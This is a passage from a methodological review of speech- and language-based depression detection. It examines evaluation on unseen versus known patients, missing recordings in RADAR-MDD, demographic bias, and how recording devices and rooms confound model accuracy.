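The −3.57 is so low because, with one patient in the test data, R² compares the model's predictions with that patient's own average, which isn't available to the model. Giving every patient the same score produced a similar result (−3.62). On groups of new patients, the models' average error was 0.455 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.499 for a constant guess, so they were perhaps slightly better than guessing. The division by date is less realistic than it sounds, because the hospital recruited patients over three years and only three of them appeared in both halves of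 the data.

Hartnagel and colleagues conclude that models fail on unseen patients but do well once they have data from the patient. Their R² of 0.34 is not comparable with the 2% from Wadle and colleagues' earlier study, though they describe it as a 17-fold improvement. Wadle and colleagues had subtracted each patient's average from the speech features, so those features could explain only changes over time. The 0.34 also includes differences between patients, which accounted for 47% of the variance in depression ratings. A program that recognized each patient's voice and repeated their average rating would therefore get an R² of nearly 0.47 without detecting any change. The best model scored lower than that, so its score is not evidence that it tracked any patient's recovery.

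Both studies are from 2024 and used standard acoustic features. The patients were describing how they felt, but neither study gave its models the content of their speech. A current language model would probably do better on these recordings.

### RADAR-MDD

*Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)* (Matcham, Leightley and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that followed 623 people with recurrent depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam for between 11 months and two years. All of them had had at least two episodes, one of them within the previous two years. Every two weeks, an app prompted them to fill in the PHQ-8, read a fable aloud and answer a question about their plans for the coming week. They also wore a fitness tracker, and their phones recorded data such as location and screen use in the background.

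The study's main outcome was relapse, defined as going from no or mild symptoms to a depressive episode within six months. A clinic would most like to predict this event, but a corpus with one session per person contains no examples of it.

Tokareva, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Lexical Feature Analysis of Spoken Language for Predicting Major Depression*, analyzed the words in 5,836 recordings from 586 participants in RADAR-MDD. A few features were associated with symptom severity, but predictions were near chance, even with modern embeddings. This contrasts with the results from the German diaries, although both studies used phone recordings and text embeddings. One likely reason is that everyone in RADAR-MDD had a history of depression, so a model could not improve its predictions by separating patients from healthy people. The German diaries also asked people how they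 felt last week, which invites them to mention symptoms. RADAR-MDD asked about their plans, and Tokareva and colleagues list this prompt as a possible reason for the weak results.

Two earlier speech analyses from the project, both from 2023, were more encouraging. One found that speech rate and loudness were associated with symptoms, although Hartnagel and colleagues note that its results apply to the group as a whole and reveal little about change in individuals. In the other, *Classifying depression symptom severity*, Campbell, Dineley and colleagues (2023) sorted about 8,000 recordings from roughly 270 participants into high and low severity and found that personalized models did better than general ones. Some of that advantage may again come from learning each person's average. If a patient scores above the cutoff in most fortnights, a model that has learned this will usually be right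 without detecting any change.

### What a personalized model needs

The simplest way to personalize a model is to measure a patient's usual level and interpret new recordings relative to it. A more ambitious approach is to fine-tune a general model on the patient's recordings, or train a new model on that patient alone, so that it learns how the patient's speech changes with mood.

All of these personalized systems train on people who also appear in the test, as in speaker leakage. Leakage is a problem because the study reports accuracy for new people after testing the model on people in its training data. A personalized system is meant only for patients who have supplied labeled recordings, so it can legitimately train on those recordings. A fair test still has to use recordings made later than the training data and compare the model with a simple rule, such as repeating the patient's average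 or last score.

Dividing recordings at random or taking every other one fails the first condition, because the model trains on recordings from just before and just after the one it has to predict. Ganesan and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the diaries of 20 people. The model had smaller errors than a constant guess on randomly chosen diaries and on future days, but larger errors on new people (0.757 points against 0.619 on a five-point scale).

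The number of labeled sessions a patient must supply depends on the version. In the constructed example, scores vary around the patient's average with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the average of n sessions has a standard error of 3/√n. This is 1.5 points for four sessions and 1 point for nine, which is manageable.

Learning how a patient's voice or wording follows their mood takes far more data. If the true correlation is 0.30, about what Ganesan and colleagues found within people, around 85 independent sessions give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than a year and a half of weekly diaries, or over three years at RADAR-MDD's pace of one recording a fortnight. A correlation of 0.50 would require only 29 sessions. A model that starts from what it has learned about other people needs fewer sessions, and Hartnagel and colleagues recommend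 this approach for patients who have just begun recording.

The sessions also have to include both good and bad periods. A model can't learn from thirty recordings of a stable year how the patient sounds when a relapse begins. Even long studies capture few such changes. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) describes a Korean corpus of 89 older people with mild cognitive impairment, recorded once a year for three years. Only 18 of them changed between depressed and not depressed, 21 times in total.

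More frequent recording helps. In *Towards the Objective Characterisation of Major Depressive Disorder Using Speech Data*, Lewis, Fedor and colleagues (2025) collected 3,374 recordings from 71 patients over 12 weeks, about 48 per person. Ganesan and colleagues also found that a model generally predicted the next day's symptoms better when given several past diaries instead of one.

The patient completes a questionnaire for every labeled session, so the clinic already has the scores that the model is learning to predict. Collecting these labels is worthwhile only if the patient can later stop filling in the questionnaire, or if the model can use recordings to detect changes between questionnaires.

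### Missing recordings

Few people record themselves for as long as these models require. In the German diary study, the median participant made two recordings, and a quarter made only one. Fewer than a quarter reached the 10 diaries needed for a personal model, so the results on change come from an unusually persistent minority. In the sleep deprivation study, 8 of the 30 patients had no usable data, although hospital staff were there to help them. Four never recorded a video, one recorded videos without speaking, one made only two videos, and two had no sound because of technical faults.

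RADAR-MDD retained participants well for a long study, with about 80% staying for as long as the study allowed. But the median participant completed only 12 speech tasks, when the median time in the study, 541 days, allowed for about 38. The median participant completed 21 PHQ-8 questionnaires over the same period, so people were less willing to provide the recordings that might replace the questionnaire than to fill it in.

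Matcham and colleagues found little evidence that people who were more depressed at the start provided less data. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people stop recording during their worst weeks. If they do, data will be missing when monitoring matters most, and testing a model only on completed recordings will overstate its performance.

Data that phones collect in the background is also often incomplete, even though participants don't have to do anything. In RADAR-MDD, 97% of participants provided some location data, but only 18% did so on more than three-quarters of days. Only 110 of the 623 participants had more than half of the expected data for every type of measurement, which is what a multimodal model would need. The study also lost access to call and text-message logs in January 2019, when Google changed the permissions for Android apps. Any model that relied on those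 logs would have stopped working partway through the study.

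## Do the systems work for people unlike those recorded?

Most kinds of people never take part in the studies from which a model learns the signs of depression. If a clinic's patients differ from the participants in language, culture, sex or age, the model's accuracy on the corpus may be a poor guide to its accuracy in the clinic.

### Where the recordings come from

Of the 68 voice studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 13 came from China, 11 from the United States, 8 from Germany, 5 from Australia, 2 from Brazil, and 1 each from India and Chile. None of the single-country studies came from Africa, Southeast Asia or an Arab country, though the review covered only publications in English and may have missed some local work. Studies of language models have a similar bias. Of the ten screening studies in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, seven used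 English data, two Mandarin, one German and one Thai.

Many corpora also come from a single hospital or a narrow age group. For *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded 143 people aged 18 to 22 at one hospital in Hainan, China. They excluded anyone with another mental disorder, a severe physical or neurological illness, or a substance use problem. Such criteria reduce confounding, but they also exclude many of the patients a clinic would need the system for.

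The table shows the make-up of five collections. The last two are the US video collections that Bilalpur and colleagues used to test facial models in two settings.

| Corpus | Women | Men | Age or race, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 87 | 102 | 78 White, 51 African American, 28 Hispanic |
| E-DAIC | 103 | 168 | – |
| Hainan corpus | 77 | 66 | All aged 18 to 22 |
| Mothers talking with their children | 148 | 0 | 126 White, 20 non-White |
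| Patients in treatment | 32 | 18 | 43 White, 7 non-White |

Most participants in both DAIC corpora are men, although depression is more common in women. The E-DAIC figures come from *U-Fair* (2025) and leave out four participants.

Most research groups could not check their results by race. According to *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025), gender is the only demographic attribute that comes with DAIC-WOZ, while MODMA also has age. The racial breakdown in the table is from *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) by Junias, Kini and Chaspari, who got the data from Jonathan Gratch, one of DAIC-WOZ's creators.

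### Language and culture

People express distress in different ways, so a sign of depression in one group may not indicate it in another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied Facebook posts by 868 people in the United States who had filled in the PHQ-9. Half were Black and half White, and the two groups had similar ages and proportions of women. Among White users, those with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as many earlier studies had found. Among Black users, the use of these words did not vary with depression. The same was true of five groups of words about feelings such as worthlessness, despair and not belonging.

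A model trained on White users' posts predicted PHQ-9 scores with a correlation of 0.39 for other White users, but only 0.13 for Black users. With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.31 to 0.47 and from 0.04 to 0.22, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained only on Black users' posts did no better, with a correlation of 0.13 for other Black users, so the usual remedy of training on more people from the neglected group did not help here.

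Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone or speech rate. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting could explain the result. Facebook posts are fairly public, and people who face prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations. Posts also give a model little context, and BERT, one of the models in the study, was trained on far less text than newer models. De Freitas added that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves. A test on private speech with a current model would help settle the question but would need a far larger sample than DAIC-WOZ provides.

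Grammar can also weaken a marker of depression. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a Korean study, found no link between first-person pronouns and depression severity. One explanation in the paper is that Korean speakers often leave out the word for "I". Chinese speakers can leave it out too, yet Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* that students with depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when recalling bad memories. The Korean patients all had bipolar disorder, which may also have hidden the pattern.

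Other signs seem more widespread. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared depressed and healthy speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia. The depressed speakers used fewer words and had a more negative tone.

Average accuracy by language doesn't show how much culture matters. In a subgroup analysis, Fisher and colleagues found that text models were less accurate in English (77%) than in Chinese or other languages. But more than half of all the estimates in their review came from the DAIC corpora, so the English figure may mostly reflect how hard those interviews are to classify.

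### Sex and age

Women's and men's voices differ in pitch, and voices change with age, so a model has to separate these differences from the effects of depression. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* notes that normal changes in nerves and muscles can make an older person's speech resemble that of a depressed person. Cognitive impairment can also slow speech and lengthen pauses, and several studies in that review did little to rule it out. A model trained on the Hainan students could not have learned these distinctions.

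Some studies report clear differences between the sexes. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* tested classifiers on voice messages in which Brazilians described their past week. One type of classifier had an AUROC of 0.945 for women (95% confidence interval 0.869 to 0.997) and 0.745 for men (0.571 to 0.910). The other six classifiers also did better for women, but they add little independent support because they were tested on the same recordings. The men's interval is wide, ranging from nearly useless to very good performance.

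*Diagnosis of depression based on facial multimodal data* also found higher F1 scores for women than for men in almost every comparison, whether the models used the face, the voice or both. Models for a single sex did better than models for a mixed group, as expected if the signs of depression differ between men and women. However, F1 partly depends on the share of people in a group who are depressed. If a model has the same sensitivity and specificity for both sexes, its F1 will be lower for the sex with less depression. The study suggests that unequal numbers may explain why F1 was higher for women.

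### When group membership predicts the label

A model can also learn which groups have more depression in its training data and raise the score of everyone in those groups. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts 24 depressed participants among the 63 women (38%) and 19 among the 79 men (24%) in the combined training and development sets of DAIC-WOZ. In the test set, the rates are almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men.

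The calculation that Polak and colleagues used for pooled corpora shows how much a model could gain from this. Suppose a program knows only each person's sex and gives every woman a higher score than every man. Its AUROC on the training and development sets is

[24 × 60 + ½ × (24 × 39 + 19 × 60)] / (43 × 99) ≈ 0.58.

Pairs of the same sex are ties and count as half. On the test set, the same program gets 0.49. Sex alone is therefore a weak shortcut in DAIC-WOZ, but it could help a model on the development set, where many studies report their results.

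*Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) tested whether models use this shortcut. The study rebuilt an earlier network and retrained it on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men, 14 of each. With spectral features, average F1 on the development set fell from 0.627 to 0.539. With the raw sound wave, it hardly changed in one version (0.604 to 0.609) and fell slightly in another (0.648 to 0.617). This suggests that the spectral model relied on sex, although the development set has only 7 depressed women and 5 depressed men.

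Hu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without discarding data. They trained one network on sex alone and another on sex and speech together, and for each new person subtracted the sex-only score from the combined score. They report less bias and better overall detection than with two older methods, but their test set has so few depressed people that classifying one of them differently changes the sensitivity for women or men by 14 percentage points.

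Several demographic facts together can predict depression better than sex alone. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* trained models on patients and controls in Aachen, Germany, and tested them on 39 people in Oldenburg. A model that used only age, sex and years of education had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 63% for the speech model. With the speech features corrected for age and education, the speech model's accuracy was 59%. All three confidence intervals overlap, so the differences could be due to chance. But the speech model did not clearly outperform the three demographic facts, so the test does not show that it detects much in the voice.

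### Three languages in RADAR-MDD

RADAR-MDD used the same app and questionnaire at its three sites, which makes it easier to compare languages. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) used 2,890 English, 812 Spanish and 820 Dutch recordings. About three-quarters of the recordings were from women. Participants' answers about the coming week averaged only about 30 words and were transcribed by speech-recognition software.

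Perez-Toro and colleagues converted each transcript into embeddings with one of seven language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They then trained a small classifier on the embeddings to tell whether the speaker's PHQ-8 score was 10 or higher. All seven language models are older than those now in general use. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

To separate bias in the language models from imbalance in the recordings, the team repeated the experiment with four selections of data, each with equal numbers of high and low scores. One selection was also balanced across four age groups, another between women and men, and a third by both age and sex. The table gives the balanced accuracy, averaged over the seven models.

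| Groups made equal | English | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62% | 68% | 61% |
| Severity and age | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| Severity and sex | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Severity, age and sex | 58% | 57% | 55% |

Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that the models generally did best in English, followed by Spanish and Dutch, but each language comes first in at least one row of their averages. Equalizing both age and sex significantly changed the scores of six of the seven models, while equalizing sex alone did so for none. The scores of one model, pretrained on Reddit posts about mental health, differed by about 20 points between women and men. The researchers link this to Reddit's mostly male users.

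The effect of equalizing the groups is hard to interpret. The paper reports using 208 recordings for every experiment, with 15% for testing. That is about 31 recordings, so each one changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points. However, nearly all the individual scores behind the first row are consistent with test sets of 266 English, 66 Spanish and 86 Dutch recordings. If the first experiments used more data, accuracy may have fallen in the later ones partly because the models had fewer examples to learn from.

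The study is therefore good evidence that results vary with which speakers are selected, but weak evidence that any one language or group is at a disadvantage. It had no usable data on ethnicity, education or income, because balancing the groups on those too would have left too few recordings.

### How many people a comparison needs

DAIC-WOZ has 56 or 57 depressed participants, depending on the count. A subgroup may include only ten of them, in which case each person changes the model's measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points. If the model flags eight of the ten, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

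Comparing two groups takes many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, a study needs about 290 depressed people in each group. At DAIC-WOZ's rate of depression, that means nearly 1,000 participants per group. With 36 depressed people in each group, a study could reliably detect only a difference as large as that between 80% and 50%.

Junias and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on DAIC-WOZ transcripts and found lower sensitivity for groups with fewer depressed participants. Sensitivity was 71% for White participants, 46% for African American participants and zero for Hispanic participants. But by their count, only 3 Hispanic participants were depressed, compared with 9 African American and 21 White participants. When they trained the model to focus on whichever group had the largest error, sensitivity rose to 88% for Hispanic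 participants and fell to 63% for White participants.

The order changed again with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model. Given one labeled interview as an example, the model had a balanced accuracy of 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants. This fits De Freitas's argument that newer models and private conversations might give better results for Black speakers, but nine depressed people are too few to confirm it.

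Some labels may also be wrong. Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed participants where Hu and colleagues count 57. The smaller number is close to the 43 in the training and development sets, so Junias and colleagues may have treated the 14 depressed people in the test set as healthy.

A model can score well on fairness by flagging nearly everyone as depressed, which makes it useless for screening. Junias and colleagues also tried a penalty for unequal errors between groups, which raised sensitivity to at least 98% in all three groups. Their fairness measure compares only sensitivities, so the score was almost perfect. But balanced accuracy was about 57%, which implies that the model cleared only about 15% of the people without depression. Measures that also compare false alarms avoid this problem, but they still need enough people in each group. When Bilalpur and colleagues compared facial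 models by race on the patient interviews, only seven of the patients were not White.

Larger samples give some encouraging results. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of speech and wording on 671 calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. It measured agreement between predicted and actual PHQ-8 scores with the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls if predictions are scattered or consistently too high or low. The correlation was similar for women (0.53) and men (0.54), and among age groups it was highest for people aged 65 and over (0.61).

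Agreement was less even across social groups. Karlin and colleagues used zip codes to sort members into four levels of social vulnerability, based on factors such as poverty and housing. Concordance was 0.61, 0.54, 0.47 and 0.44, from the least to the most vulnerable group. They note that low values mostly occurred in groups of about 100 people or fewer, and recommend at least 200 per group. But small samples make estimates less certain without systematically lowering them, and the most vulnerable group also had the lowest value in their larger development set (0.46, compared with 0.61 for the least vulnerable).

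The paper also reports the same AUROC, 0.81, for all 11 subgroups, including one with only 51 people. Chance alone should make these figures differ by a few points, so they may just repeat the overall result. The concordance figures are more informative. They provide stronger evidence that the model works equally well for women and men than that it works equally well for people in rich and poor neighborhoods. Ellipsis Health, which developed the model, ran the analysis. The company had no data on race or ethnicity, so even with this large sample it could not test whether the difference that Rai and colleagues found on Facebook also occurs in private calls.

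## How much do results depend on the microphone, phone or room?

The room, the microphone and the phone's software all change the sound of a voice before it reaches a depression model, so the same sentence can give the model different input on different phones. If researchers record patients in one setting and healthy volunteers in another, a model can learn to tell the two groups apart by the setting.

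### From mouth to model

A voice reaches the microphone both directly and by reflection from walls and furniture. The reflections arrive slightly later, so they blur the speech and fill short pauses with echo. Background noise matters more when the speaker is quiet or far from the phone. Microphones also pick up some frequencies more strongly than others, in a pattern that varies by microphone model.

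Phones also process the sound. Automatic gain control turns up quiet passages and turns down loud ones, so loudness varies less, which is also what researchers look for as a sign of depression. Noise suppression can cut off the soft ends of words. Most apps then compress the file, discarding detail that a listener is unlikely to miss but that a model may use.

A digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. Traditional telephone audio has 8,000 samples per second, so it contains nothing above 4,000 Hz and loses much of the hiss in "s" and "f". This changes what some standard features measure. The alpha ratio, for instance, compares the energy between 50 and 1,000 Hz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 Hz, but a telephone recording has nothing in the top quarter of the upper band. Saving the file at a higher rate later does not restore the lost frequencies.

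### Jitter, shimmer and pauses

Noise damages some features far more than others. Two of the most fragile are jitter and shimmer, which measure how irregularly the vocal folds vibrate. If Tᵢ is the duration of one vibration cycle and Aᵢ is its amplitude, then

jitter = mean of |Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ| / mean of Tᵢ

shimmer = mean of |Aᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ| / mean of Aᵢ

High jitter makes a voice sound shaky, and high shimmer makes it sound hoarse. Both formulas use absolute differences, so random measurement errors can't cancel out. Jitter rises whether an error makes a cycle look too long or too short.

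Even small errors matter. At 200 vibrations per second, each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds. If noise causes random errors in locating the start of each cycle, with a standard deviation of 0.025 milliseconds, a perfectly steady voice would have a measured jitter of about 1%. In the German study described below, patients and controls at the first hospital differed by about a quarter of a percentage point on two jitter measures. Noise could easily hide a difference that small, or create one if the patients' room was noisier.

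Pauses last much longer than vibration cycles, so even an error a thousand times as large, 25 milliseconds, changes a one-second pause by only 2.5%. Pause measurements also hold up well in moderate noise, but they still depend on software correctly detecting silence. Echo can hide a pause of a tenth of a second, and software that uses a fixed loudness threshold can mistake background noise for continuous speech.

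### Two German hospitals

*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, the study that tested Aachen's speech models in Oldenburg, is the most detailed comparison of recording sites. It included 96 people in Aachen and 39 in Oldenburg. At both hospitals, a tablet on a desk in a quiet room played the same recorded instructions, and participants told one positive and one negative story from their lives. Aachen used an iPad Pro and Oldenburg a Samsung Galaxy Tab S7, each with its built-in microphone. Neither hospital fixed the distance between mouth and tablet.

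An earlier study of the Aachen participants reported an AUROC of 0.93. When the team trained new models in Aachen and tested them in Oldenburg, the best speech model had an AUROC of 0.63. It flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people.

Shimmer and jitter help explain the false alarms. The table gives group averages for one shimmer measure and one jitter measure from the negative story, and for the first mel-frequency cepstral coefficient (MFCC), a spectral feature, from the positive story.

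| Feature | Aachen, healthy | Aachen, depressed | Oldenburg, healthy | Oldenburg, depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmer | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Jitter (five-cycle version) | 1.16% | 1.40% | 1.75% | 1.56% |
| First MFCC | 85.2 | 101.8 | 104.9 | 102.1 |

Patients had higher values than healthy participants on all three features in Aachen, but lower values in Oldenburg. The healthy participants in Oldenburg also averaged higher than the patients in Aachen, so a model that had learned to associate high values with depression would flag many of those healthy participants. The statistical tests for these reversals accounted for age, sex and education.

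The researchers attribute the reversed shimmer and jitter to recording conditions, which is plausible, but a different tablet alone is not enough to explain the reversal. If the Samsung tablet had added the same amount to everyone's shimmer, the patients would still have had the higher values. If noise had drowned out the real difference, the two groups would have looked alike. A reversal requires something that affected patients and healthy people differently at one of the hospitals, such as how loudly they spoke or how far they sat from the tablet. Nobody spoke into both tablets, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the equipment from differences between the speakers.

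The participants in Aachen and Oldenburg differed a great deal. Patients had an average BDI score of 26 in Aachen and 16 in Oldenburg, so there was less depression for the model to detect in Oldenburg. Healthy participants were 26 years old on average in Aachen and 42 in Oldenburg. About two-thirds of the Aachen patients took antidepressants, compared with just over a quarter in Oldenburg, although the team found no difference in speech between medicated and unmedicated patients. The Aachen participants also told their stories at the end of a session that included tasks in a brain scanner.

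The BDI is a questionnaire and doesn't depend on a microphone, so its results give some idea of how much severity mattered. In Aachen, patients averaged 26 points and healthy people 4, a gap wide enough to separate the groups almost perfectly. In Oldenburg, a model that used only the BDI had an AUROC of 0.82 and missed 9 of the 20 patients. The BDI therefore did worse on Oldenburg's milder cases, but its performance fell much less than the speech model's.

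The two speech results are not strictly comparable either. The 0.93 came from cross-validation within Aachen, using a different algorithm and ten features instead of twenty. The Oldenburg model's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which happens when a model outputs only yes or no and can't rank the people within each group. The drop from 0.93 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of new equipment, new people and a new model, which can't be separated using the study's results.

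The researchers conclude that timing features and MFCCs are more robust than shimmer and jitter, but their figures only partly support this. The first MFCC also reversed direction. Patients had more total pause time than healthy people when they told the negative story (47 seconds against 17), but their stories were also much longer (81 seconds against 31). Pauses took up 58% of the average patient's story and 56% of the average healthy person's, so most of the difference in pause time comes from how long people talked. The average length of an unbroken stretch of speech rose with BDI scores in Aachen (a correlation of 0.43) and fell with them in Oldenburg (−0.23). Timing is easier to measure on a poor recording, but its relationship to depression can still differ between groups of people.

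### Classifying silence

If equipment and rooms leave traces in a recording, a model may be able to use them even when the recording contains no speech. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested this on five medical speech corpora. They used software to find the parts of each recording without speech, joined these parts, and trained a classifier on them. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data.

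The clearest result comes from a corpus of people who stutter, some recorded in a clinic and others at University College London. A classifier identified the recording site with a weighted F1 of 0.89 from silence alone and 0.85 from the full recordings. It could not have relied on diagnosis, because all the speakers stutter. If a corpus recorded its patients at one of these sites and its controls at the other, a model could score well by recognizing the recording site.

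The evidence is weaker for depression. On E-DAIC, weighted F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.75 with full recordings and from 0.66 to 0.74 with silence, depending on the features. Jouaiti and Ma see such results as a sign that models may be using information outside the speech. But labeling everyone non-depressed would give about 0.66 if 66 of the 275 participants are depressed, by their count, or about 0.56 if 86 are, by Ishikawa and Duke's. The models may have found a reliable clue in the silence, but they seem more likely to have learned very little from either input. The first second of each recording, which usually contains no speech, gave exactly the same scores as the full recording for all three feature sets.

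### From the laboratory to people's own phones

Researchers have known about these problems for a decade. Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016), in *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, added noise and echo to recordings from the AVEC 2014 competition. Models based on standard MFCCs did far worse when the training and test recordings had different conditions. Models using features designed to resist noise did much better, and detection was more robust for spontaneous speech than for reading aloud.

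Recordings from real phones combine many such changes. *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions* (Huang, Epps and colleagues, 2018) used 16 hours of speech from 887 people, recorded on a variety of smartphones. The researchers kept only the segments that software rated as very likely to contain speech, and adjusted the features for differences between phones. With both steps, F1 matched or exceeded that from long, clean recordings made in a single environment. *Domain Adaptation for Enhancing Speech-Based Depression Detection in Natural Environmental Conditions* (Huang, Epps and colleagues, 2020) reported that systems trained on laboratory speech still did not generalize well to everyday recordings. Both studies predate current speech networks, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model could achieve today, but the mismatch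 they describe remains.

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based early depressive symptom screening using MAX-Net*, trained a network on recordings of the Hainan students made in an acoustically controlled room. Its AUROC was 0.945 on other students from the same corpus and 0.586 on MODMA. The paper attributes the drop to differences in recording conditions, language and tasks, but both corpora are in Chinese. The labels also differed, since most of the students labeled as having depressive symptoms had PHQ-9 scores between 5 and 9, whereas MODMA's patients had a psychiatrist's diagnosis. As in Oldenburg, too many things changed at once to attribute the drop to the room.

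Smartphone recordings aren't necessarily naturalistic. *Automatic Depression Detection Using Smartphone-Based Text-Dependent Speech Signals* recorded 318 Korean speakers reading set texts into a smartphone, always in a quiet environment.

The Brazilian study *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* came closer to everyday use. Its 160 participants recorded themselves on their own phones, wherever they were. The researchers trained seven classifiers on messages from 86 people and tested them on 74 others from a different institution. For women, the best classifier was right about 33 of 36 (92%), using recordings in which they described their past week. For men, the best was right about 28 of 35 (80%), using recordings in which they counted from 1 to 10.

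The training messages were flawed because patients had sent theirs to their doctor or the doctor's secretary while they had symptoms, whereas healthy volunteers picked messages from their daily routine. A classifier could have learned how people sound when they contact a doctor. But in the test, both groups did the same two tasks, so this shortcut could not have raised the scores. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can work on uncontrolled phones, at least for telling patients from volunteers without any mental disorder. However, it comes from the best of seven classifiers on a few dozen people.

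Some false alarms came from recordings with loud background noise or other people talking, so a healthy person on a busy street may be more likely to get a positive result. The researchers noted whether some of the phones ran Android or iOS, but did not report accuracy for each system. Every message went through the same app, so the study doesn't show how accurate the results would be if a clinic used a different one.

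Timing features have some support outside the laboratory. In smartphone recordings from 585 RADAR-MDD participants, *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* linked symptoms to how fast people spoke, whether or not pauses were counted. But Sha and colleagues found almost no correlation between depression and either speaking rate (−0.08) or jitter (−0.02) in their clinic patients. Those patients read aloud, which leaves less room for a person's natural pace than free speech does.

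### One voice on two devices

The cleanest way to measure a device's effect would be to record the same sentence on several devices at once, but none of the depression studies above did this. In a study of smoking, *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* (Glover and Duhamel, 2022) compared recordings of 31 smokers on a handheld recorder with recordings of their phone interviews. The phone recordings seemed to contain electronic interference, and a long, steady "ah" gave the lowest jitter and shimmer. However, the participants read a text into the recorder and talked freely on the phone, so the type of speech changed along with the device.

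*Using Acoustic Speech Patterns From Smartphones to Investigate Mood Disorders* (Flanagan, Chan and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Gideon and colleagues of calls from 37 patients with bipolar disorder, some using a Samsung Galaxy S3 and others a Galaxy S5. With calls from both phones combined, the AUROC was 0.57 for detecting mania and 0.64 for detecting depression. After the team adjusted its processing for the different devices, these rose to 0.72 and 0.75. Each phone had its own group of patients, so some of the gain may reflect differences between people. Still, if two Samsung models two generations apart can affect accuracy this much, a service that accepts any phone faces a much larger problem.

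### Cameras and phone sensors

Video has similar weaknesses, but researchers have hardly measured them in depression detection. A camera that records 30 frames per second captures a 150-millisecond blink in four or five frames. At 10 frames per second it captures the blink in one or two, so software will miss some blinks and misjudge others. In dim light, a camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs quick facial movements. A phone lying on a table films the face from below, which changes the apparent angle of the head and eyes. This matters because a lowered head and gaze are among the signs that video models use.

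Bilalpur and colleagues' two video collections differed in too many ways besides the camera to show how much the camera matters. Researchers could test this by filming the same interviews with several cameras and comparing the model's scores.

The data a study can collect from a phone depend on its operating system. Apple's iOS does not let ordinary apps read call or text-message logs, but Android apps can do so with the right permissions. Those permissions can also change, as they did during RADAR-MDD. Call recording can depend on the phone's brand too. Because Apple had removed a call-recording function, Glover and Duhamel had to put iPhone calls on speaker and hold a separate recorder next to the phone, which added a second loudspeaker, room and microphone to the recording chain.

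Missing sensor data can also mislead a model. People with iPhones and people with cheap Android phones tend to differ in income and age, both of which are related to depression. If the phones also differ in which data they fail to record, a model could use the pattern of missing data as a proxy for income and age. Designing the model to tolerate a missing modality would let it keep working but would not remove this shortcut.

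### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same equipment. This works in a clinic, though someone still has to keep the distance to the microphone constant. It is harder at home. Glover and Duhamel mailed recorders to 49 people and received initial recordings from 31. Requiring special hardware also removes the main attraction of voice screening, which is that people already own a phone.

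Developers can instead choose features that are less sensitive to recording conditions. The German team recommends replacing jitter and shimmer with one such feature, cepstral peak prominence, which measures how clearly the regular vibration of the voice stands out from the rest of the sound. But its correlation with depression was 0.00 among the patients Sha and colleagues studied.

Adjusting for each device has better support. A microphone multiplies the strength of each frequency by some factor, and taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

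log(recorded strength) = log(voice) + log(microphone factor)

A microphone affects the recording in the same way for everyone who uses that model of phone. Software can therefore average the recordings of many speakers on one model and subtract that average, which removes the microphone's effect and leaves the differences between speakers. Averaging over a single speaker would also remove that person's usual sound, which may be related to their depression. Background noise adds to the voice before the logarithm is taken, so subtraction doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues suggested that adjusting features by gender, phone manufacturer or speaking task may work better than training a separate model for each. Adjusting by phone relies on every phone having a similar mix of users. If most of a clinic's patients have one brand and most of its healthy volunteers have another, subtracting each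 brand's average also removes part of the difference between the groups.

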